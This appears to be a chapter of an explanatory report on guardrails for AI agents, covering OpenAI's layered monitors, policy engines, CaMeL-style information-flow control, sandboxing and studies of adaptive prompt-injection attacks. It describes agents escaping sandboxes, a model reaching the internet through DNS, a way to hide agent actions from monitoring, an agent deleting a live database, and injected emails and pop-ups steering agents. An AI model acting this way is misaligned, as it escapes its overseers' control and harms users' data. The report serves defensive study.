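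### OpenAI's monitor and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI monitors its agents on a much larger scale, mostly to alert people rather than to block individual calls. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of several layers, in which checks that use little compute select the activity that more intensive checks examine. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the layer that uses the least compute consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. It can't estimate how many harmful cases the probes miss from the alarms alone, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they classify as safe. If the later layers find three harmful cases in that sample, the probes have probably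 missed about 60 in all.

The next layer is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the case to an investigating agent, which can review the monitored agent's whole history and run code to test the evidence. For its most sensitive work, OpenAI adds a comparison with network records before the system alerts a person. This partly addresses the sequence monitor's weakness, because network records may show traffic that the monitored agent's transcript leaves out.

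OpenAI skips the probes when it monitors training runs for its most advanced models and its own use of Codex, and has the model read the transcript directly. That model runs at the end of each turn, or when the agent condenses its earlier work to make room in the prompt. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An attack that takes days leaves time to respond to an alert from these checks, but Dana's salary list would be gone before anyone read the alert.

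OpenAI claimed in August 2026 that its reasoning monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The claim concerns the monitoring system it had at that time. While investigating the incident, the company had used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting exactly the behaviour that occurred. A monitor improved with knowledge of an attack should do well on a recording of that attack, so this is little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

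OpenAI gave a more precise account in October, after replaying the recorded behaviour with its current monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. The news site Diario TI points out that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation had been published.

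METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to assess an earlier version of the monitoring system, as it stood on or before 21 July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also estimated that only about 75 to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has since fixed the faults that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Their review therefore neither confirms nor refutes the result of the replay.

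OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through auto-review, a tool-call monitor that it offers to Codex customers. Auto-review uses another model to judge any call that needs extra permissions, then blocks the call or refers it to the user. In OpenAI's own preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Blocking those calls might have stopped the agents without waiting for a person to respond.

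A live case from September is better evidence that the monitors work, because nobody could adjust them to it in advance. During a training run, a model got onto the internet through DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. One success doesn't show how many other escapes the monitors missed, and this account also comes from OpenAI.

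Before OpenAI published its August report, Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from raising useful alarms across millions of records. The base-rate example supports this broader objection. Replaying a known attack tests whether the monitor catches it, but not whether the people on call would have picked out that alarm from all the others that day.

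They would also have had to act on it, unlike the responders who let the test continue in June. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule might have stopped the agents in June. OpenAI can keep the rule only if severe false alarms are rare, because 1,000 a day would constantly interrupt its researchers' work.

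## How do guardrails that enforce fixed rules work?

A policy engine is a guardrail in which ordinary program code applies explicit rules to each action. It gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, whereas a model that judges Dana's assistant may allow an email one day and block the same email the next. A developer can read the engine's rules, test them and sometimes prove things about them, but somebody has to write them in advance, in terms a program can check.

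### The reference monitor

The basic design comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A user might write a program to take over the operating system and read files above his clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a remedy called the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

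Anderson sets three requirements for the part of the system that does this checking. One is that it run on every access. If a harness checks each call to the mail tool but Dana's assistant can also run shell commands, the assistant can use them to send email without a check.

A guardrail must also be tamper-proof. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that lists its own permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 attacks on real agents. It classifies one attack on the programming agent Amp, which let an attacker run arbitrary commands, as a failure of tamper resistance.

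Finally, the checking code must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements. Anderson applies all three requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions would be far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it.

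A language model that judges an agent's actions is much further from meeting the size requirement. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy.

Anderson's design also assumes, among other things, that the system always knows which user it is serving. That assumption is weak for an agent, because the file service can confirm that a request comes with Dana's login but not whether Dana or a stranger's email prompted it.

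### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor of this kind. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) establishes this limit for a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it before a step that would break the rule. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs.

Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A safety property meets three conditions:

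- It is possible to tell whether a run breaks the rule by looking at that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

To state the last two conditions formally, let *P*(σ) mean that the run σ obeys the rule, and let σ[..*i*] be the first *i* steps of σ. If *P* is false for a partial run τ, it must be false for every continuation of τ. If *P*(σ) is false, *P*(σ[..*i*]) must already be false for some *i*, and the monitor can act at that step.

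"Never email an address outside the company" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of sending. "Tom eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long the assistant has gone without replying, it might reply on its next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

Adding a deadline doesn't guarantee that Tom gets a reply. "No more than 20 calls without a reply" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by stopping the assistant after the twentieth call, but Tom still has no answer. "No more than an hour without a reply" is also a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the assistant stops. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

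A monitor also cannot enforce secrecy in its full sense. For example, the assistant might be set to write "yes" to Tom if the company's salary bill is above a million pounds and "no" if it is below. The reply reveals something about salaries, but the record of a single run contains only the word "yes". To detect the leak, a monitor would have to compare this run with others that never happened. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks things that may be harmless.

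### One rule, five tool calls

"No outside message after private data has been read" is a stricter rule of this kind, and Schneider uses almost the same one as his first example. A program can enforce it with a two-state machine. It starts in the state "clean", in which it allows every call. A call that reads private data moves it permanently to the state "private", in which it allows every call except one that sends a message outside.

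In this example, private data means the contents of any file in Dana's folder. Dana asks her assistant to reply to Tom, but a forged email in her inbox contains an instruction to send the salary list to a stranger.

| Call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the email | clean | allow | clean |
| 2. Look up Thursday in the calendar | clean | allow | clean |
| 3. Search the folder for file names | clean | allow | clean |
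| 4. Open the salary list | clean | allow | private |
| 5. Email the list to the stranger | private | block | private |

The machine stops the theft without checking whether the email is suspicious. It would also have stopped the assistant from sending the salary list by mistake.

Now suppose the email is genuine. The first three calls are the same, the fourth opens the budget, and the fifth sends it to Tom. The machine classifies this as the same sequence as before, a private read followed by an outside message, so it blocks the fifth call even though Dana had asked for it.

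Doshi and colleagues describe the same conflict in their calendar agent. A rule against sending email after listing events would have kept the medical appointment secret, but it would also have stopped the agent from telling Bob the new time of his meeting, which was its purpose.

A developer can make the rule more precise. If somebody labels the budget as a file that Tom may see, opening it need not change the state, but the labels must be kept up to date. Doshi and colleagues suggest sorting sequences of calls into those to block, those to require, those to allow without asking, and those that need the user's confirmation. An agent might need confirmation to email a client, for example, but not a colleague.

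Schneider's limit applies to rules that require a sequence of actions, because a monitor can block an agent's calls but cannot make it take the next step. Suppose a rule says that after moving a meeting, the agent must email every attendee. A monitor can refuse all other calls until the agent has sent the emails. But if the agent stops before sending them, no one hears about the change unless the harness can send the emails itself.

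The two-state machine also depends on its definitions. "Outside message" has to cover every way of getting data out, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In EchoLeak, the data left through a request for an image. The definition of "read" matters just as much. If the assistant saves a salary figure in its memory and a new session begins, a machine that resets with each session will start as if nothing has been read, even though the figure is already in the prompt.

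### Policy engines for tool calls

Developers need a convenient way to write such rules for many tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to the user's son, Bob. The trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is missing from a list of verified family members, and the enforcement is to ask the user first. The agent can pay the son immediately but has to ask before it pays a new colleague who is also called Bob.

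A guardrail can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or make the model reconsider its plan. Making the model reconsider is the weakest option because it leaves the decision to the model, which the rule was meant to control.

Wang and colleagues tested a programming agent on 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories, totalling 58 programs, the agent hadn't written the requested fault, so there was nothing to flag. The rules flagged about 91% of the remaining programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

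They also tested an agent that controls a robot, using ten categories of hazardous instructions. Without rules, it carried out 79% of the instructions in the worst category, and with rules it carried out none in any category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lists the things that may get wet, so the robot can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. The robot would also refuse to fill a vase that wasn't on the list.

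These results are good partly because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The experiments show that a short rule can express many kinds of hazard and be checked in milliseconds, but not how often a developer would think of the right rule before an accident.

AgentSpec's bank rule checks one call at a time, while *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) focuses on combinations. The system collects facts about each tool from its description, its behaviour in a test environment and, where possible, its source code. The developer states rules in a logic program, and a solver works out what follows from them to decide whether to admit the tool and, later, whether to allow each use of it.

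In the main example, one tool reads a company database and another updates a project page on GitHub. The system accepts both tools because neither can both read private records and send them out. The task also permits both actions. But when the agent reads the database and then tries to update the page, the rules block the sequence because private records could end up on an outside service. This works like the earlier two-state machine, except that a developer can also declare a particular transfer safe.

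The rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score mostly confirms that the program does what they intended. Their tests with some rules removed are more informative. An ordinary program without the rules about combinations handled all 12 single-step scenarios correctly but allowed four multi-step ones that it should have blocked. A language model given the same facts and the full rules also got all 20 right, but only 15 after the researchers removed the explicit rules from its prompt.

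Deciding which tools to admit was harder. With all the evidence, including source code, the logic program rejected seven of eight malicious tools, but it also rejected two of eight harmless ones and put restrictions on the other six. One of the harmless tools it rejected was a program for controlling a terminal, which by its nature can run other programs. Without the source code, the logic program rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones.

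Comparing a tool's description with its behaviour might have exposed postmark-mcp, since a mail tool's description would be unlikely to mention secretly copying emails to a stranger. The developer would have had to repeat the check for version 1.0.16, because earlier versions behaved as described.

### CaMeL and information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks individual pieces of data, whereas the two-state machine treats everything the assistant sends after a private read as dangerous. Each piece carries a label that records where it came from or who may see it. The label stays attached when a program copies or combines the data, and ordinary code checks the labels before a sensitive action.

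A language model mixes everything in its prompt. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that can give the model's output the labels of everything the model has read. No output goes unlabeled, but the paper acknowledges that the method "may be overly conservative". If the prompt includes a private salary list, for example, even the reply "Thursday at three is fine" is labeled private. Other researchers have tried identifying which messages influenced an answer, then regenerating the answer from those messages alone.

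Google DeepMind's CaMeL reduces the mixing by using two models. It builds on Willison's pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. A privileged model plans the work and issues the tool calls without ever reading untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but can't call tools.

In CaMeL the privileged model writes its plan as a program. For Dana's request, the program might contain these steps:

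1. Open the latest email from Tom.
2. Ask the quarantined model which day he proposes.
3. Look up that day in the calendar.
4. Find the newest budget in the folder.
5. Send the answer and the budget to the address for Tom in Dana's contacts.

An ordinary interpreter, not a model, then runs the program. The planner wrote the program from Dana's request before anyone opened the email, so the attacker's faint paragraph can't add a sixth step. Only the quarantined model reads that paragraph, and the worst result is a false answer, such as Friday instead of Thursday.

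A false answer can still do damage if it is used in the wrong place. For example, a plan might take the recipient's address from the email instead of Dana's contacts. A rule on the mail tool can use the labels to refuse any recipient address that came from an email, or any attachment that the recipient isn't entitled to see. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the interpreter attaches the labels, so a model that has read hostile text cannot change them.

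#### What CaMeL guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Separating the models guarantees that only the planner decides which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Separation doesn't stop hostile data from influencing the details of a call or the outcome of a condition, so the labels and the rules that use them have to prevent that.

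The guarantee therefore holds only if Dana's own request is honest, the interpreter has no faults, the data is labelled correctly from the start, and every sensitive tool has a suitable rule. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the tools need a clear meaning, such as "send an email". It is hard to write a useful rule for an agent whose only tools are mouse clicks and keystrokes.

Choices within the plan are a weak point. Suppose a plan pays an invoice today if the supplier's email marks it as overdue, and otherwise waits until the end of the month. The amount and the bank account come from Dana's records, so their labels are fine. But whoever writes the email decides whether the payment goes out today. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels are insufficient for some plans if they track data but not the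 choice between branches.

*The LLMbda Calculus* finds a related gap in CaMeL's tracking, which adds no label when a program skips a step. If the plan sets an answer to "no" and changes it to "yes" only when a secret condition holds, an unchanged "no" also reveals the secret. More generally, the paper states that such a guarantee "holds only where the tracking reaches".

Natural language makes the tracking even harder. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that methods developed for ordinary programs miss information that a model passes on by rewording it, letting it influence a decision, or storing it in memory for a later session. In 400 scenarios of their own, their system, NeuroTaint, was substantially better than FIDES at detecting when data had travelled from a source to a sensitive action. It still can't guarantee that it has found every route.

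Someone also has to supply the labels. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP servers be required to declare what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. An agent could then automatically refuse to pass private data to a tool that writes to external systems, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". A company can rely on such labels for its own tools, but the labels on an unknown developer's tool are only that developer's claims. For example, postmark-mcp would presumably have been declared an ordinary mail tool.

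#### What CaMeL can't do

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that both CaMeL and FIDES had strong results on AgentDojo. The design works least well when untrusted data determines the steps of a task. If Dana says "do whatever Tom asks in his email", the planner can't write a plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email.

That limitation affects open-ended requests, which were also the ones attackers exploited most easily in *AutoDojo*'s tests. The design therefore prevents a stranger's email from setting the steps where that is most dangerous. But people want assistants largely so that they don't have to spell out each step. A benchmark in which most requests list their steps would understate how much the limitation would matter in Dana's office.

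### Sandboxes, network limits and withheld credentials

Policy engines act only on calls that pass through the harness. If Dana's assistant can write and run a program, that program may open files and network connections without making another tool call. Isolation sets limits in the operating system or the network, so they apply to any program the agent runs.

A sandbox exposes only chosen files and programs. If it contains the client folder but not the personnel folder, the assistant can't open the salary list, however persuasive the forged email is. Limits on outbound traffic restrict where data can go, usually by blocking every address that isn't on an approved list. Withholding credentials limits what the agent can do on the services it can reach. The harness can store Dana's mail password outside the prompt and use it only after a call has passed the checks, so the model never sees the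 password and can't reveal it.

Earlier cases exposed a weakness in each of these. OpenAI's agents escaped from their separate sandboxes through a package service they all shared, and the EchoLeak researchers got data out through an approved Microsoft address. A network filter can block a connection to an unapproved server, but if the assistant is allowed to use the mail service, the filter generally can't distinguish an encrypted message containing the budget from one containing the salary list.

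A rule has to apply at a level where the effect of an action is clear. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser. A rule about clicks would be useless, because the same click can open a page or delete an account. But every click that matters makes the browser send a request to the website, so ceLLMate applies its rules to those requests. Website developers supply information about what the requests do.

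All these measures follow the principle of least privilege, which is that each part of a system should have only the access its task needs. The developer of an ordinary phone app knows the app's task and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent receives its task as a sentence from the user. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs no other access to the user's account.

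Dana's next request may be completely different, so a developer who sets the permissions in advance must allow for everything she might reasonably ask, which is far more than any single request requires. Permissions that change with the task would be tighter, but something would then have to work out the right ones from each request.

Jing and colleagues extend isolation to systems with several agents. They suggest that dividing memory and giving agents different privileges may stay effective for longer than filtering messages for suspicious text. Dividing memory would at least have left OpenAI's agents without their message board.

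### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a fixed design rule that requires a person to be involved if an agent has all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta.

Dana's assistant has all three, so its developer could remove one. The developer could let it read only mail from inside the company, which would block the forged email but also Tom's real one. The developer could instead deny it access to private files, so that it could still arrange the meeting but not send the budget. Or the assistant could write a draft and leave Dana to send it, which is probably the least inconvenient choice.

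The two-state machine works on a similar principle but acts later, removing one of an agent's capabilities only after the agent has used a particular other one. A developer could combine the two ideas by recording whether the assistant has read both a stranger's text and a private file in the current session, and asking Dana to approve outgoing emails only if it has. She would get fewer requests than if she had to approve every email.

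The protection from user approval depends on whether users read what they approve. Claude Code users approved more than 90% of permission prompts, and most of the testers in an Anthropic study accepted a plainly dangerous command. Users might read prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them, but a harmful request, such as one to send a file to "Tom", could still look normal.

The Rule of Two also does little to prevent accidents. Replit's agent deleted a live database without being influenced by a stranger's text. An agent that couldn't read such text but had the other two capabilities could satisfy the rule and still do the same damage.

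### Permitted actions and unwritten intentions

An action can be permitted by the rules and still be a mistake. If Dana's folder contains three budgets and the assistant sends Tom last year's, every check may pass, because Tom is an approved recipient, he may see the file, and the mail tool is the right tool. CaMeL would run a mistaken plan as reliably as a correct one if the plan broke no rule.

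The problem gets worse when the permission covers a broad category. An agent that may issue refunds up to £100 can issue a thousand wrong refunds. A developer who foresees this can add a limit on the daily total, which is easy to check. A rule requiring that each refund be deserved is much harder to write.

People also leave out intentions that seem too obvious to mention. Dana never told her assistant not to log in with the finance director's password. A fixed rule that allows only the accounts on a list can block that login without anyone having to foresee it. But such a list controls which accounts the assistant can use, not what it uses them for. Dana might be happy for the assistant to tell Tom that she is away on Thursday and horrified if it told him that she had a job interview, though both facts could come from the same calendar entry.

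Labels can sometimes capture such a distinction, as in the calendar agent's rule about who may see each event, but only if someone has thought of the distinction and recorded it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent often has no developer's intention to go by, only the user's request, which may leave out a lot.

The rules may also be wrong. Ravindran and Deochake stress that a system that always gives the same answer can be consistently wrong because of a bad rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact about a tool. Such errors are easier to fix than a model's, since a developer can find the rule responsible and change it. Until then, the error will recur whenever the same situation arises, and an attacker who discovers it can exploit it reliably.

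### Fixed rules in current products

The simpler fixed rules are already in common use. Christodorescu and colleagues write that practical deployments commonly combine approval requests, narrowed permissions and logs. Claude Code uses fixed rules to decide which actions can skip its classifier, such as edits inside the user's project. OpenAI's auto-review judges only the Codex calls that need extra permissions, so Codex also applies a fixed boundary first. Jing and colleagues also see products moving towards separating the model from the parts that carry out its actions.

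The more ambitious designs have much less of a track record. Doshi and colleagues have checked their rules only in a formal model. The evidence for ToolGuardian comes from 16 tools. Wang and colleagues have published AgentSpec's code and connected it to LangChain's widely used framework, but their results come from benchmarks. The results for CaMeL and FIDES also come from a benchmark, AgentDojo. None of this evidence comes from an office where people rely on the agent every day and report when a rule hinders their work.

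Many agents lack even basic isolation. Those that NVIDIA's red team exploited usually had weak access control, unrestricted network access or exposed passwords. Developers could have fixed much of this with established methods that don't require tracking labels.

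## How well do guardrails hold, and what do they cost?

Meta's PromptGuard 2 stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on AgentDojo, but nobody had designed those attacks to get past it. Several guardrails that did well against a fixed list of attacks have failed badly against adaptive attackers, who see how the defence responds to each attempt and adjust the next one. Stacking guardrails can help, though often by less than a simple calculation suggests. Each guardrail also takes time and blocks some legitimate work, and a few have introduced new ways for a system to fail.

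### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

All their attacks used the same loop. An attacker proposes some text, scores how well it works, keeps the best attempts and revises them. In some experiments, a program ran the loop using reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, or the gradients of the model under attack. In others, people ran it by hand in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

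| Kind of defence | Defences | Successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

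Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompt sandwiching and spotlighting, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

The detectors failed partly because many successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace requests. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of genuine messages.

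The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced tasks its own designers had chosen, or similar ones. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal emailing Dana wouldn't see that score, but could often buy the same product and practise on it first. Secrecy gave only modest protection in the one case where the researchers measured it. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% with full knowledge.

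People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest's participants collectively succeeded in every case.

None of the 12 defences limits an agent's permissions through fixed rules, so the results are weak evidence about policy engines or sandboxes. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on public web pages are unsophisticated.

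### A filter that kept three secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports a defence that did hold. The researchers put three secrets, including a database access code, into a chatbot's standing instructions. A second model tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and learning from the replies. The researchers compared nine configurations, one of them undefended, in more than 20,000 attacks.

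In the longer tests, each configuration ran until it leaked nearly everything or reached 500 rounds. A screen on incoming messages failed first, at round 39. Rules telling the model never to reveal credentials lasted until round 49, and marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84. Telling the model to rank its developer's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. Only the two configurations with an output filter reached 500 rounds. The filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions.

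Deep and colleagues then repeated the test on those two configurations and report finding no leak in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the total for each configuration.

The task was very narrow, since the chatbot had no tools and only a few known pieces of text to protect. The filter and the program that scored the attacks both looked for exact matches, so the scoring program was unlikely to catch a leak that the filter had missed. A reply that gave a secret in code, or spelled it out letter by letter, could have passed the filter and counted as safe, as the researchers acknowledge. They don't report how many legitimate replies the filter blocked, and some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

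The result helps to explain which fixed rules are likely to last. The screen that failed at round 39 also used fixed patterns in ordinary code, backed up by a model. It had to match every way of asking for a secret, whereas the output filter only had to match the secret itself. A developer could use an output filter to stop Dana's assistant from revealing a password. Protecting the salary list would be harder, because the assistant could reveal salary information without copying anything from the list, for example by writing that the finance director earns twice as much as her deputy.

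The study also shows that a short test can be misleading. After 25 rounds, the configuration with rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked only trivial fragments, and only 0.4% of the time, so a developer who stopped there would have thought it nearly secure.

### Fake pop-ups on web pages

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, University of Utah, November 2026) tests agents that use websites. An agent receives an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest television on a shopping site, and encounters a pop-up that asks it to sign in or prove it is human. The pop-up looks harmless, but its button leads to a page the attacker controls or downloads a file. The attack succeeds if the agent enters text into the fake sign-in page, grants a permission or requests the file.

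One type of agent sees only screenshots, while the other also receives a list of the buttons and links on the page. The fixed attacks used the same pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive attacks, a language model rewrote the pop-up for each defence, with up to ten rounds of attempts per page. The table gives success rates for the three defences that made the most difference to the fixed attacks, and averages across all the defences tested.

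| Defence | Page-reading agent, fixed | Page-reading agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context defence | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

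Most of the defences had barely worked even against the fixed pop-ups, so the adaptive averages of about 92% do not show a collapse. Several had stopped nearly all attacks in an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly stated what the attacker wanted, but hiding that purpose was enough to defeat them, even when the attacks did not adapt.

SnapGuard's performance dropped the most. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check on how visually complex the page was, and the attack pages happened to be plain. That check stopped helping once the attacker could change how the pages looked. DeAction, which uses a model to compare each action with the user's task, dropped less on the page-reading agent, but it had stopped few attacks there to begin with.

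The agents used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and worked on mock websites. A stronger model might ignore more of the pop-ups. But the attacker was also a small model and had only ten rounds. Pages that had worked on one agent also succeeded, unchanged, an average of 84 to 95% of the time against agents running on two other open models.

### Can layers make up for weak parts?

A common reply is that no guardrail has to be perfect if there are several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the calculation behind this reply. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

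Now suppose that 5% of attacks beat all three layers for one shared reason, such as reading like normal business emails. The joint miss rate is then at least 5%, 50 times the first answer. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other 95%. If those misses are independent, they add only about 0.01 percentage points to the joint miss rate. Almost all the attacks that get through do so because of the shared weakness, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely lower the rate.

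#### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much such failures overlap. The test used 1,119 actions an agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. One guardrail used 174 rules to search each action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that judged each action.

Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. The rules missed 13.4% alone but 1.3% when combined with one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Adding the rules to that judge therefore caught more dangerous actions than adding the other Claude judge, even though the rules missed more on their own. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

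Some of the overlap between judges probably arises because certain actions are hard for any model to assess. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains, and estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the combined system. Adding rules about cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the combined system caught nothing new because the judges were already catching those cases.

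These results have two large limitations. First, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection from areas they hadn't been written for, so a rule layer can fail independently of a judge and still be of little use. Second, no attacker adapted to the guardrails. An attacker who knows both the rules and the judge can look for actions that neither catches, and an average over ordinary cases is least informative about such attacks.

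#### Layers under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards against adaptive attackers, using jailbreaks on older and smaller models. Without any safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. One safeguard, a separate model trained to classify harmful requests, cut that to 3% on its own. Another reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The classifier let through 19% of attacks of a different kind.

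Guardrails that are weak alone can sometimes protect better in combination. Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from their combined defence and tested the remaining measures, each of which had eventually failed badly alone. Together, these leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the worst leak scored too low to have included any of the three secrets in full. This was a single run with exact-match scoring, but it is a reason not to dismiss layers altogether. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails, but they don't give a success rate for the combinations.

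For Dana's assistant, a second model that reads the same email is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. A rule that blocks sending private files to unfamiliar addresses doesn't depend on how the email is worded, so it fails for different reasons. That makes it a more promising second layer, provided it covers every way of sending a file.

### Blocked work

Adding guardrails also increases false alarms. An attack has to get past every guardrail, but any one of them can block a harmless action. If three guardrails each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

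The stack of seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed built refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. Both figures are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because the test included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Even so, a developer who tested each safeguard separately would have underestimated how much the stack would interfere with useful work.

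On the web-agent benchmark, DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the page-reading agent and in 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. On some of those pages, the most suspicious element was a cookie banner. Zhang and colleagues at Utah also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero, but the retrained detector flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the page-reading agent, up from 1.1% for both. It had apparently learned to associate pop-ups with attacks. The improvement was also measured against the fixed attacks, so it may not hold if attackers adapt again.

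Other guardrails reduce task completion less. LlamaFirewall's two monitors and AgentSpec's rules each lowered the share of tasks completed by only four or five percentage points. Figures like these can leave out some losses, such as the open-ended requests that CaMeL can't plan.

### Delay and computation

A program can check most fixed rules in milliseconds. Asking a model to judge is slower, and in the Hong Kong experiments on combined updates, checking every action added more than a minute to each task.

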